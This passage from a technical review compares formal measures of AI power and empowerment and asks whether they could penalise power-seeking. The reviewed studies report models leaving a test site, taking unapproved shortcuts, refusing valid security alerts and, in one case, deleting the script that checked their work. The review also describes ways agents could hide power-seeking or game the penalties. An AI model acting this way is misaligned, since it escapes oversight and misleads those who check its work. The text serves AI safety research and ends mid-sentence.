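Chance can affect POWER without affecting empowerment, even in a very small case. Suppose an agent can choose between two coin tosses, one that puts it permanently in room 1 or 2 and one that puts it permanently in room 3 or 4. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because the final room always shows which toss it chose. An agent that can choose between rooms 1 and 2 with certainty also has 1 bit. If the reward for each room is an independent random number between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.62 for the agent with the coin tosses and 0.67 for the other.

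Discounting also avoids the sharp cut-off of a horizon, but POWER still changes little when an agent makes a gain that is easy to reverse. If the agent can move between two states in one step each way, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, for rewards between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has the same weakness.

AUP does avoid one problem with POWER, which lets gains and losses cancel. AUP takes the size of the change for each goal before adding the changes together. With γ = 0.9 and equally likely goals, taking the card gains 0.1 for the hall with the card and 0.09 for the vault, and loses 0.1 for the hall without the card. The average change is 0.018, but the average size of the changes is 0.058. A penalty on changes in POWER could therefore miss an agent that gave up some abilities to acquire others.

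### A junction with three exits

The main example in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is a junction from which the agent can go left, go right or shut down, and can never come back. The right side has two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left side also has two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must leave the other on the next step.

With γ = 0.9 and an independent random reward between 0 and 1 for each state, the scores are:

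| State | POWER | Empowerment, final state | Empowerment, four-step path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Left, where the agent can stay | 0.59 | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Right | 0.67 | 1 bit | 4 bits |

If empowerment counts only the final state, it gives left and right the same score at every horizon, because the agent can finish in either of two states on each side. POWER is lower on the left because an agent that prefers the second state there can occupy it only every other step. Empowerment also differs between left and right if it counts whole paths.

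The theorems concern what happens when rewards are rearranged among the states. If a reward function makes the left more valuable than the right, swapping the rewards of the two sides makes the right more valuable. The reverse doesn't always work, because the right has an option that the left lacks.

Suppose the options from one state include a relabelled copy of the options from another. Turner and his co-authors prove that, across all rearrangements of any set of rewards, the state with more options has higher POWER than the other at least as often as it has lower POWER. Under further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal at least as often as the alternative.

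A broader theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. They tend to end up in whichever part of the world offers more states or cycles to settle into. Shutdown is usually represented as a single state with no exit, so most rearrangements of the rewards among states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In the junction example with random rewards, going right is best 47% of the time, going left 29% and shutting down 24%.

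These results cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe. Even there, higher POWER doesn't always mean that an action is optimal more often. The paper describes a world in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions, because a few very high returns can raise the average without changing what most agents should do. The paper also explicitly leaves open the question of when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

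### What the theorems leave open

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines how much these theorems support the fear that AI systems will seize power. He objects that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are much less extreme than permanently disempowering humanity. An agent could satisfy the theorems by shutting itself down, if it regarded shutdown as the best outcome.

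He also objects to counting rearrangements. Someone who meets an old lady could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most rearrangements of the correct moral values would count against helping, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably decent person to attack her. Similarly, designers choose a reward function, and the number of bad ones they could choose doesn't show that they will choose badly. Turner and his co-authors accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

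Thorstad adds a problem he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. By the same theorems, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. If Turner et al. accept this, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would care little which sheep it counts, they can no longer draw conclusions from shutdown being a single state.

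Dreamland is a problem for the measures as well as the theorems. With ten states and random rewards, an agent trapped there has a POWER of 0.91 and a one-step empowerment of 3.32 bits, compared with 0.67 and 1 bit on the right of the junction. Both scores are higher in dreamland because the modeler divided doing nothing useful into more states.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that power is a common goal. He points out that earlier theorems assume a particular kind of goal, usually a discounted sum of rewards, or a particular kind of world. His framework covers any agent that maximises expected utility, however it ranks final outcomes. If one option makes available everything that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others,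 and he proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict in every case which one such an agent is more likely to choose.

His proof compares two kinds of influence, which are easy to calculate with four possible outcomes:

- The agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- The agent can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

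An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the power to rule that outcome out, because it is then certain to succeed, whereas the power to promote an outcome would give it a 5/6 chance. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the power to promote it, which gives a 1/2 chance of success, compared with 1/3 from ruling an outcome out. Which option gives more power depends on which kind of agent is more common.

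Empowerment is nevertheless higher for ruling an outcome out (0.42 bits) than for promoting one (0.21 bits). POWER is 0.6 for both if rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, but a different distribution would make the two values unequal. Tarsney thinks power is a better guide to behaviour when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

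### From goals achieved to bits of control

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig connect goals and control with a series of inequalities in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They consider a robot helping a person whose goal it doesn't know. The person has one of N equally likely goals, and no course of events achieves more than one of them.

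The new quantity is goal revelation, the mutual information between the person's goal and the states that follow. It measures how much somebody could learn about the goal by watching what happens. The full result is

floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

The argument has three steps:

1. An observer guesses the person's goal by checking which goal has been achieved. If people usually achieve their goals, the guess is usually right, so events must reveal at least a certain amount about the goal. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts the observer's error rate into this minimum.
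2. The goal can affect events only through the person's actions. Events therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the information the actions transmit. This is realised influence, a version of effective empowerment that allows for feedback.
3. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could transmit, and the person's actual behaviour is one of those ways.

The floor follows from the measure of individual power that Heitzig and Potham proposed. If e is the largest error rate that this measure allows, the floor is

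B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. If guessing at random would do as well, the floor is zero. With two goals that the person achieves 90% of the time and no extra weight on reliability, e is 0.1, h(e) is 0.47 and the floor is 0.53 bits.

Realised influence can exceed revelation if the person acts partly at random, because random choices affect events without reflecting the goal. The two are equal if the person always acts the same way for a given goal in a given situation. Empowerment can still be much larger than either, since a person needs at most log₂ N bits to pursue N goals.

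Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the derivations and drafted the text under one author's direction. Other Claude instances and Google's Gemini then looked for errors. The paper is a preprint, but its two counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

### Seven switches and four rooms

The inequalities don't work in reverse, so high empowerment doesn't guarantee that any goal is attainable. In the paper's example, a person starts in a hub connected to four rooms, and each possible goal is to enter one of them. There is also a board of seven switches that has no effect on the rooms. The person acts for three steps, and the robot decides which controls work.

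If the robot enables the board and blocks the rooms, the person can flip one of seven switches or wait at each of three steps. That gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable paths, or 9 bits of empowerment, although the person can't achieve any of the four goals.

If the robot enables the rooms and freezes the board, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub. There are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible paths, or 3.70 bits. The person can now achieve every goal with certainty, and what happens provides the full 2 bits of information about which goal they had.

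| What the robot enables | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals attainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | none |
| Rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | all four |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches. The original measure, which counts only final states, also favours them, giving 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the rooms, so the result doesn't depend on counting whole paths. Adding switches or time can widen the gap without limit. However, the example depends on the list of goals, and someone who wanted to make patterns on the board would rank the two arrangements differently.

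### Controls that do the wrong thing

Outcomes can reveal people's goals without people achieving them. Suppose a lift with two buttons takes passengers to the floor they chose 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down. An observer who sees where a passenger ends up learns 0.9 bits on average about where that passenger wanted to go. If the wires behind the buttons are swapped and passengers keep pressing the same buttons as before, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, because each destination still corresponds to one wish. But nobody reaches the floor they wanted, and the lower bound derived from goal attainment drops from 0.53 bits to zero.

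Empowerment wouldn't detect the swap either, because the buttons still give the same amount of control. The example assumes that passengers never learn to press the other button.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds, each with 50 states, to see how often the measures disagree when nobody has designed a counterexample. In every state, the person had eight actions, each with random chances of leading to five outcomes, which were also the five possible goals. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

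Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the worlds, and revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Both rates are far above the 2% expected from two random picks among 50 states, though the researchers describe the agreement as close to a coin flip. The state with the most revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment, so these two measures usually came close even when they disagreed.

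The researchers acknowledge that the simulated worlds favoured agreement between the measures. These worlds had no useless switches or swapped controls and lasted only one step. Agreement fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew, so the simulations provide little evidence about how closely the measures would agree in a world with many irrelevant details.

### From helping a person to restricting an agent

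The same inequalities hold if an agent takes the person's place, because the agent's goal still affects events only through its actions. But a designer who wants to restrict an agent needs a different guarantee. The robot in the paper should ensure that people can achieve at least a certain amount, so the researchers conclude that guarantees have to come from measuring attainment. A penalty should instead ensure that an agent can achieve at most a certain amount, and empowerment gives the useful limit for that.

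To achieve any one of N mutually exclusive goals reliably, an agent needs at least log₂ N bits of empowerment over the course of events, so an agent with 1 bit can't reliably choose among more than two. This limit holds for any list of goals, including goals the designers never considered. A low score on attainable utility doesn't guarantee a limit on goals outside the list used to measure it, since an agent that can't enter any of the four rooms on the list may still be able to enter a fifth.

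However, the limit counts goals regardless of how much they matter, which was also the problem with the million-homes button. In the switches example, an agent that lost one point of reward per bit would lose 9 points for controlling the useless board and 3.70 for having access to the rooms. The penalty would therefore favour the situation in which the agent could achieve all four goals.

Swapping the buttons matters less for a capable agent than for a person with fixed habits. POWER and attainable utility assume that the agent does its best for each goal, so the swap would not change either score, because an agent that understood the new wiring could still go wherever it wanted.

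Goal revelation is also a poor warning of an agent's power. If an agent would spend the whole period gathering resources whatever its goal, events in that period would reveal nothing about the goal. The agent would not yet have achieved its goal, but it might be able to achieve almost any goal afterwards.

### The cost of choosing goals

POWER can take account of what the agent might want, so it seems better suited to the switches example than empowerment, but it gives the right answer only if the distribution contains the right goals. Suppose each state, including every pattern on the board, gets an independent random reward between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, POWER is 0.99 with the switches enabled and 0.83 with the rooms enabled, because the board has 128 patterns and at least one will almost certainly have a high reward. This is the same mistake that empowerment makes. If the only possible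 goals are to be in one of the four rooms, POWER is 0 with the switches enabled and 1 with the rooms enabled.

Turner and his colleagues used random rewards of this kind for AUP in their small grid worlds. These rewards worked there, but those worlds didn't contain many irrelevant details. When goals are drawn at random, whoever decides how to divide the world into states effectively chooses the distribution of goals.

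Empowerment doesn't require a distribution over goals, but using it still requires deciding which outcomes count. If the sensor shows only which room the person is in, empowerment falls to zero with the switches enabled and stays at 3.70 bits with the rooms enabled. Choosing a sensor that ignores the board solves the problem as well as choosing the right goals does.

A distribution over goals can make some differences between outcomes count more than others, though, whereas a sensor can only include or exclude a difference. In the key-card world, taking the card increases POWER by 0.018 when the vault has a fifth of the weight and by 0.045 when it has half. But designers would have to know that the vault mattered, and penalising power was appealing partly because it did not require them to know which goals were right.

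## Can these quantities be measured in language-model agents?

Most empowerment figures so far are for worlds whose states and actions can be listed. A language-model agent reads web pages, documents or terminal output and acts by writing text, such as a command. Nobody can list everything it might read or write.

That rules out calculating capacity exactly, because the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the outcome probabilities for every possible action, including those the agent has never tried. Counting how often each outcome occurs doesn't give these probabilities, since the same situation can be worded in many ways. For example, a program that compares strings would count "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" as different outcomes, even though they describe the same position.

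In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) therefore estimate effective empowerment, which depends only on what the agent actually does. They call their method EELMA.

### What effective empowerment leaves out

For an agent in state s, effective empowerment is

E(s) = I(A; S* | s),

where A is the action its policy takes and S* is the state at a random later time. The probability that this time is k steps ahead is (1 − γ)γᵏ, so with γ = 0.9 it is nine steps ahead on average. Averaging E(s) over the states the agent visits gives a single figure for the agent.

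According to the research agenda *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one-step empowerment favours varied next states that follow predictably from the agent's actions.

Suppose the agent in the key-card world is in the office without the card, and it takes the card half the time and walks out the other half. Its one-step effective empowerment is 1 bit, because the two equally likely actions lead to different states. If it takes the card every time, its effective empowerment is 0, because its action never varies. The capacity is 1.58 bits in both cases. Effective empowerment would therefore rate an agent that reliably takes power whenever it can as powerless at the moment it does so.

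The measure works in experiments because an agent's actions vary. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals, so the same agent had reason to act differently in similar situations.

### How the estimate works

EELMA needs a record of many runs, but no list of goals or rewards. It works as follows:

1. Take triples from the runs, each consisting of what the agent observed, what it did, and what it observed at some later point.
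2. Convert each text into numbers with a pretrained embedding model, then compress the result to 32 numbers with a small network. After training, different descriptions of the same state should end up close together.
3. Train the system to match each current observation with its true later observation, picking it out from others in the same batch. Do this once with the observation alone and once with the observation and the action. These are the two contrastive objectives.
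4. For each triple, subtract the score without the action from the score with it. The average difference is the estimate.

The subtraction isolates the effect of the action. With ideal training, the two scores approximate

log [P(later | now) / P(later)] and log [P(later | now, action) / P(later)],

so P(later) cancels. If a page follows 10% of the time from the current situation but 40% of the time after a particular action, the difference is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

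Each objective gives a lower bound on a mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. It can even be negative, which true mutual information never is. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may not cancel when batches are small or training is imperfect.

### Checking the estimate in two games

The researchers first tested EELMA in text versions of two games where they could compute effective empowerment directly from the underlying states. In a 5 × 5 gridworld, GPT-4o-mini moved around boxes to reach a random goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rearranged four disks on three rods. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly computed values was between 0.80 and 0.94. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings of the states.

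The estimates also varied sensibly. They were lowest when immovable boxes enclosed the agent, higher when it had an open route, and highest when it could move the boxes.

The researchers then had another language model rephrase the observations. The typical error of direct counting was 0.30 bits in the gridworld and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, while EELMA's was 0.05 and 0.13. But in an appendix, EELMA's average estimate for the rephrased Tower of Hanoi is 0.025 bits, and the true average is 0.295. That gap of 0.27 bits is hard to reconcile with a typical error of 0.13, so the claim that EELMA handles varied language is better supported for the gridworld.

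EELMA's estimates and the direct figures both depend on how the agent behaves, so agreement between them doesn't show that EELMA captures what the agent could do. Song and colleagues calculated capacity separately for these small games. As they added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below capacity and the agents earned less reward.

### Do more capable agents score higher?

Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The rules and available moves were unchanged, so the drop came from how the agent chose its moves. This matters for detecting self-improvement. Letting the agent remember its last three steps instead of none raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Reward rose and fell with effective empowerment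 in these comparisons.

The larger test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. The researchers compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on four sites. The correlation between estimated empowerment and reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three sites, but close to zero on the fourth, a shopping site. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

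With so few models, these correlations are fragile, and they depend on how one measures success. The reward was discounted, so an agent earned less if it took longer. The results for two of the models show how much this matters:

| Site | Tasks solved, GPT-4o | Tasks solved, o3 | Empowerment, GPT-4o | Empowerment, o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 24 of 187 | 28 of 187 | 0.69 bits | 0.55 bits |
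| Shopping administration | 27 of 182 | 31 of 182 | 0.46 bits | 0.36 bits |
| GitLab | 26 of 180 | 22 of 181 | 0.51 bits | 0.38 bits |
| Reddit | 15 of 106 | 18 of 105 | 0.71 bits | 0.39 bits |

o3 solved more tasks on three of the four sites, but its empowerment was lower on all of them.

When the researchers pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the number of different pages an agent visited, still did worse, with correlations of at most 0.16. But some sites give every agent a high score, so an agent's score in bits on one site is a poor guide to its power on another.

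### High scores without useful control

Qwen scored about as high as GPT-4o-mini and o3 on the Reddit site, although it did poorly at the tasks. In 43 of 106 runs, it left the test copy of the site and went to outside websites, mostly the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say this artificially inflated its score. That is a fair objection if the score is meant to measure competence, but a safety monitor should detect an agent leaving its test environment, so the high score was arguably a useful warning here.

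A second failure is harder to defend. The researchers compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve customers by calling software tools. On airline tasks, the estimate rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits. On retail tasks, where all three models failed at least 93% of the time, the estimate fell with size. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls and got a different error message for each kind of mistake. These messages recorded the agent's actions, like the observer's notebook in the earlier objection to an empowerment penalty, and the estimate counted this record as control.

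### The login case

The test closest to power-seeking used the shopping administration site. WebArena normally logs the agent in, but the researchers removed the automatic login. To do its task, the agent had to find a username and password on another page, then return and enter them. It earned no reward for any of these steps.

GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found and used the credentials in 137 of 182 runs. Without that memory it failed in all 20 attempts, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182. EELMA's scores for individual typing actions, averaged within each run, were 0.268 bits for valid logins and −0.094 bits for invalid ones, although EELMA was not given the information that logging in was important.

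The paper describes the credentials page as hidden, but WebArena's standard prompt gives its address, and the assigned task required logging in. The experiment therefore shows that the method can identify a step that gives an agent more access, but not that it can detect an agent taking access it shouldn't have.

The breakdown by action also raises doubts about what the score reflects. When averaged over actions instead of runs, the score was 0.448 bits for valid usernames and 0.210 bits for valid passwords, even though a username alone does not give access. The difference between valid and invalid usernames was not statistically significant, partly because there were only 22 invalid ones.

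A high score also doesn't show whether an action expands or reduces the agent's options, only that it affects what follows. When the key-card agent is equally likely to take the card or walk out, both actions score 1 bit. An agent could score as high for deleting its own account as for logging in. To find out whether an agent has gained power, one would have to compare the effective empowerment of the states before and after the action.

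### Newer estimates

GPT-4o and o3 are well behind the leading models of October 2026, so the EELMA figures don't indicate how much control current agents have. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) improve the estimator, but for simulated robots and mazes, not language-model agents. They warn that estimates tied to the current policy can fall far short of the maximum an agent could achieve.

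One method learns 50 different skills from recorded behaviour and adjusts them so that each leads to a recognisably different future. The mutual information between the skill and the future then estimates capacity. In a simulated game of football, the estimate was highest near the ball, where the player had the most choices. An adapted version of EELMA gave noisy estimates that captured only the broad pattern. The researchers couldn't compute the true values, so they compared the methods against what they expected to see.

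In one setting where Garg and colleagues' method failed, the recorded player nearly always dribbled when near the ball. When they made the learned skills stay too close to this recorded behaviour, the estimate collapsed at the ball, because the method no longer found the other things the player could do there. Relying on records of a well-behaved language-model agent could likewise lead to an underestimate of its power.

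### Testing what agents do with the power they have

Behavioural tests give an agent an opportunity to overstep and record whether it does, which avoids having to estimate its options. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux machine inside an isolated test environment. Each model worked through ten administration tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task, and had to write down its reasoning with every command.

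The test defines power-seeking as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination beyond what the task needs. It covers five kinds of behaviour:

- self-preservation, such as setting up a way to keep running
- increasing autonomy, such as giving itself extra privileges
- acquiring resources
- modifying the environment without authorisation
- concealing its actions, for example by deleting logs

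A model told to configure remote login might seek power by also adding its own key to the administrator's account. A model may use extra privileges without counting as power-seeking if its task requires them.

The instructions came in four versions. Some included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the checks on its work, and some included a warning that people would review its methods. Across 2,800 attempts at tasks, a language-model judge flagged 51, or 1.82%. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40. After this correction, the rates for individual models ranged from 0 for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1.03% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1.54% for GPT-5.2.

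Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half the confirmed cases, but many of them look more like confusion than power-seeking. It could see the names of upcoming tasks, guessed what they involved and started on them without instructions. Opus gave a clearer example of self-preservation when, under threat of termination, it went back to repair failed tasks so that its pass rate would exceed 70%, and its output gave this as the reason. Yet the threat alone did not raise the overall rate of confirmed cases, which was 1% with the threat and 2% without either addition to the instructions.

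The low rates also depend on what Azarm and colleagues counted. In some runs, the model received a security alert with the correct verification code and an instruction to abandon its task. Opus rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers recorded this separately as resistance to goal modification, although their definition of power-seeking includes evading oversight. Opus's responses raised the possibility that an attacker had stolen the code, so its refusals could have been misplaced caution.

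To test the judge, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power in 40 runs, and the judge flagged all of them. The judge can therefore recognise obvious cases, but this test doesn't measure how many subtle ones it missed. The reviewers checked only a sample of the attempts it had passed as harmless.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) relies less on a judge and scores the final state of the system, for example by checking whether the agent moved another team's credits without approval. Each of its seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut. Ten models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

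This test also varies the reasons for taking the shortcut. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling models that the stakes were critical made no difference. When the shortcut was permitted, models took it about 8% of the time if it helped with the task and 0.5% if it didn't. The agents therefore responded partly to its usefulness, as instrumental convergence would predict. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such behaviour doesn't reveal the model's motive or show that it was planning strategically against its users.

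### Could either serve as a training penalty?

EELMA and the behavioural tests would score some agents differently. The login stood out in EELMA's scores, but it would count as legitimate in *SysAdmin* because the task required it. If an agent added its own key every time it configured remote login, a judge could flag it, but the action would add nothing to effective empowerment because the agent always did the same thing. Neither approach measures power that an agent has but doesn't use. The models in *SysAdmin* had root permissions, the highest level of access on a Linux machine, but mostly scored near zero because they rarely misused them.

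Researchers have already used a relative of EELMA's measure in training, though to help people instead of to restrain an agent. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), the work of Ellis and co-authors mentioned earlier, trains an assistant to write the text that would give its user little empowerment to write. Its calculation uses the inequality

I(action; later state | now) ≤ H(action | now),

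where H is the uncertainty about the user's next words. The assistant can take over the predictable parts and leave the user to make the choices that matter.

An upper bound like H, used to penalise an agent's own power, would never understate effective empowerment. But the agent could bring H down to zero by always doing the same thing in the same situation, which would make it predictable without taking away any of its options. Penalising EELMA's estimate would create the same incentive. It would also discourage competence, since better agents usually score higher. And the estimator would need retraining as the agent's policy changed. Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA as a training objective to improve agents, but they haven't tried this and warn that optimising for empowerment could encourage agents to game the metric.

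A judge's score would be easier to subtract from a reward. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) already uses a language-model judge to score responses from checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 (copies saved during training) from 0 to 1 for behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Turning such a score into a penalty would push the model to avoid whatever the judge recognises, and it might do so by seeking less power or by concealing its power-seeking better. *SysAdmin* gives some reason to worry about concealment, because GPT-5.2 deleted the script that checked its work after repeatedly failing one task's official tests.

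Even with a perfect judge, this would penalize an agent's actions rather than the options it holds. The agent could obtain a root password for a legitimate task, keep it, and lose no reward until it misused the password.

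## Would a penalty notice self-improvement?

An agent can also gain power by getting better at working out what to do, without obtaining a password or anything else. Turner's 2018 proposal for attainable utility preservation (AUP), *Towards a New Impact Measure*, describes itself as "seemingly taking major steps to neutralize" three of Omohundro's drives, including the drive to self-improvement.

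Under this argument, the penalty for an improvement depends on how many goals it helps with. A better routine for bending wire helps a paperclip maker make paperclips and do little else, while a general planning algorithm helps with almost any goal and should therefore incur a much larger penalty. Turner expected an agent under this penalty to make only the small, task-specific improvements that its job required.

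He also explained why the agent couldn't avoid the penalty by choosing when to improve itself. The agent in the 2018 proposal plans within a fixed period, such as 100 years, and an improvement is useful only if it makes the agent more capable for at least one step of that period. If attainable utilities are calculated at least as far ahead as the agent plans, they should include the gain, but with a shorter horizon they might not. For example, an agent that plans for a century could start a 20-year research programme, and attainable utilities that cover only the next ten years wouldn't include the benefits.

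Turner called this a conjecture and acknowledged that he couldn't treat self-improvement formally within his framework. Attainable utility assumes the best possible course of action, so the agent's own planning algorithm doesn't enter the calculation. Replacing a poor algorithm with a good one doesn't change the best course of action or its score. The argument therefore works only if the measure reflects what the agent can work out for itself instead of what an ideal planner could do in its place.

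### A door with a four-digit code

An invented example shows the difference. An agent stands at a locked door with a keypad. It has to enter one of 10,000 four-digit codes, and a wrong code disables the keypad permanently. The agent's sensor shows only whether the door opens.

On the true channel, one code opens the door and the others leave it shut. The agent's choice can produce two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit, whether or not it knows the code. The result is different if the calculation uses the agent's beliefs. An agent that doesn't know the code gives each one the same 1-in-10,000 chance, so it expects the same result whatever it types, and its empowerment is 0. Once it learns the code, its empowerment is 1 bit. (If it could also walk away, the figure beforehand would be 0.00005 bits, because typing something would at least give it a tiny chance.)

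Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call these two versions objective and subjective empowerment. They calculate a similar rise for an agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm contains cheese, the other gives a shock, and a cue shows which is which. The agent can go left, go right or look at the cue. Before it looks, left and right offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one option and the agent has 1 bit. After it looks, its three actions lead to three different observations, so it has 1.585 bits. An observer who could see the cheese would calculate 1.585 bits from the start.

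The rise also depends on what the agent observes. In a standard software version of the maze, the observations include the agent's position, so its actions are already fully distinguishable before it looks at the cue. Similarly, if the sensor at the door also displayed the digits typed, every code would give a different reading. Empowerment would then be 13.3 bits both before and after the agent learned the code.

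An agent normally has to calculate its empowerment from its own model of the world, and Salge and colleagues note that uncertainty in the model lowers the result. Jung and colleagues had an agent learn its model from experience, and its empowerment estimates became more accurate as it learned. But learning can also lower the estimate. An agent that is certain of the wrong code calculates 1 bit of empowerment, then 0 when it discovers the mistake. Wilson and colleagues would prefer to measure "true empowerment", what the agent can actually do given its mistakes and preferences, but they have no working definition of it.

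Using beliefs isn't enough to detect better thinking, however. Suppose the agent already knows that the code is the last four digits of the smaller prime factor of a certain 300-digit number. It has all the information it needs, but its current algorithm would take centuries to find the factor. Then it invents a much faster algorithm and calculates the code. An ideal reasoner with the same information would have known the code all along, so a measure based on its beliefs doesn't change:

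| Basis of the calculation | Agent reads the code on a note | Agent calculates the code from facts it already has |
|---|---|---|
| True channel | 1 bit before and after | 1 bit before and after |
| Beliefs of an ideal reasoner with the agent's information | 0 bits, then 1 bit | 1 bit before and after |
| The agent's own beliefs | 0 bits, then 1 bit | 0 bits, then 1 bit |

Like the calculated code, a new planning algorithm lets the agent do more with information it already has. Relative reachability and POWER are both defined using the best possible policy for the true world, so neither would change in either case.

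The measures based on the true channel also barely register the agent's use of the code. They count the agent as able to open the door from the beginning, so its measured power hardly changes when it does. A penalty that doesn't register an improvement may therefore not register its use either.

### Optimal values and learned values

The keypad gives the same results for attainable utility. Suppose the auxiliary reward is 1 for opening the door, with no discounting. The optimal Q-value of standing at the keypad is 1, even for an agent that doesn't know the code, because the best policy is to type the right digits. The value calculated from the agent's own beliefs is 0.0001 before it learns the code and 1 afterwards.

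In the experiments with AUP, most agents learned their Q-values by trial and error. Suppose the agent gets one attempt each day, the code never changes, and all its Q-values start at 0. Its best Q-value stays at 0 until it happens to type the right code and learns from the result, and then rises to 1. Learned values therefore do increase with the agent's ability.

But the penalty compares an action with the no-op using the same set of Q-values. When the agent makes its lucky guess, the Q-values for typing and waiting are both still 0, so the penalty is zero. The agent then updates its Q-values, but the penalty never compares the new ones with the old ones. It could discourage self-improvement only if the agent predicted the gain before making it.

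An agent could in principle make such a prediction, because it can expect a long calculation to reveal the code without knowing what the code will be. But its model would have to include its own knowledge and software in the state, and the states in AUP's grid worlds describe only the board. Heitzig and Potham make a comparable allowance in their measure of human power by assuming that people calculate imperfectly. Even a correct prediction might produce only a small penalty if the agent could do the same calculation one step later, as with taking the key card.

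### Measures that depend on the agent's policy

Effective empowerment depends on what the agent actually does, so better reasoning can change it. When Song and colleagues tested language-model agents without the instruction to reason step by step, the agents' scores fell sharply, even though the true capacity stayed the same. If an agent had learned to reason this way on its own, its score would have risen.

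Model size had a less consistent effect. Effective empowerment rose clearly with size for the Qwen2.5 models, but not for Gemma-3 or Llama 3.2. A monitor that relied on effective empowerment could therefore miss some increases in size.

Whether effective empowerment rises depends on how much the agent's goals vary. At the keypad, an agent that types codes at random has about 0.0015 bits, because it occasionally opens the door. If it learns the code and always opens the door, its effective empowerment falls to 0, like that of the agent that always took the key card. Knowing the code raises the figure, to as much as 1 bit, only if the agent sometimes wants the door open and sometimes wants it shut. Wilson and colleagues make a similar point about the maze. An agent that always wants the cheese will always look at the cue and then go to the cheese, so it has no effective empowerment, even though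 it solves the maze perfectly.

Another approach is to keep the maximum in the definition of empowerment but take it only over policies the agent could run. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* allows this, and notes that excluding policies that need too much computation or memory reduces an agent's empowerment.

This limit makes no difference at the original keypad. Typing any particular four digits takes almost no computation, so the allowed policies still include the one that opens the door. But suppose the keypad displays a new 300-digit number each time and asks for the last four digits of its smaller prime factor. An agent without a fast factoring algorithm has at most about 0.0015 bits, and an agent with one has 1 bit. This version of the measure responds to a general skill instead of a single fact, so it is better suited to detecting self-improvement. Applying it to a real agent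 would require knowing which policies that agent could run.

### Using the agent's own reward

In 2020, Turner proposed a version of AUP for very capable agents, in response to a loophole in the choice of auxiliary reward. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for staying switched on. An agent could build a machine that monitors which goal the agent is pursuing and restricts the agent whenever that goal is survival. The agent's attainable utility for survival would then stay the same, while it became far better able to achieve its actual goal.

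Turner's solution was to use the agent's own task reward, R, as the auxiliary reward. The penalty becomes

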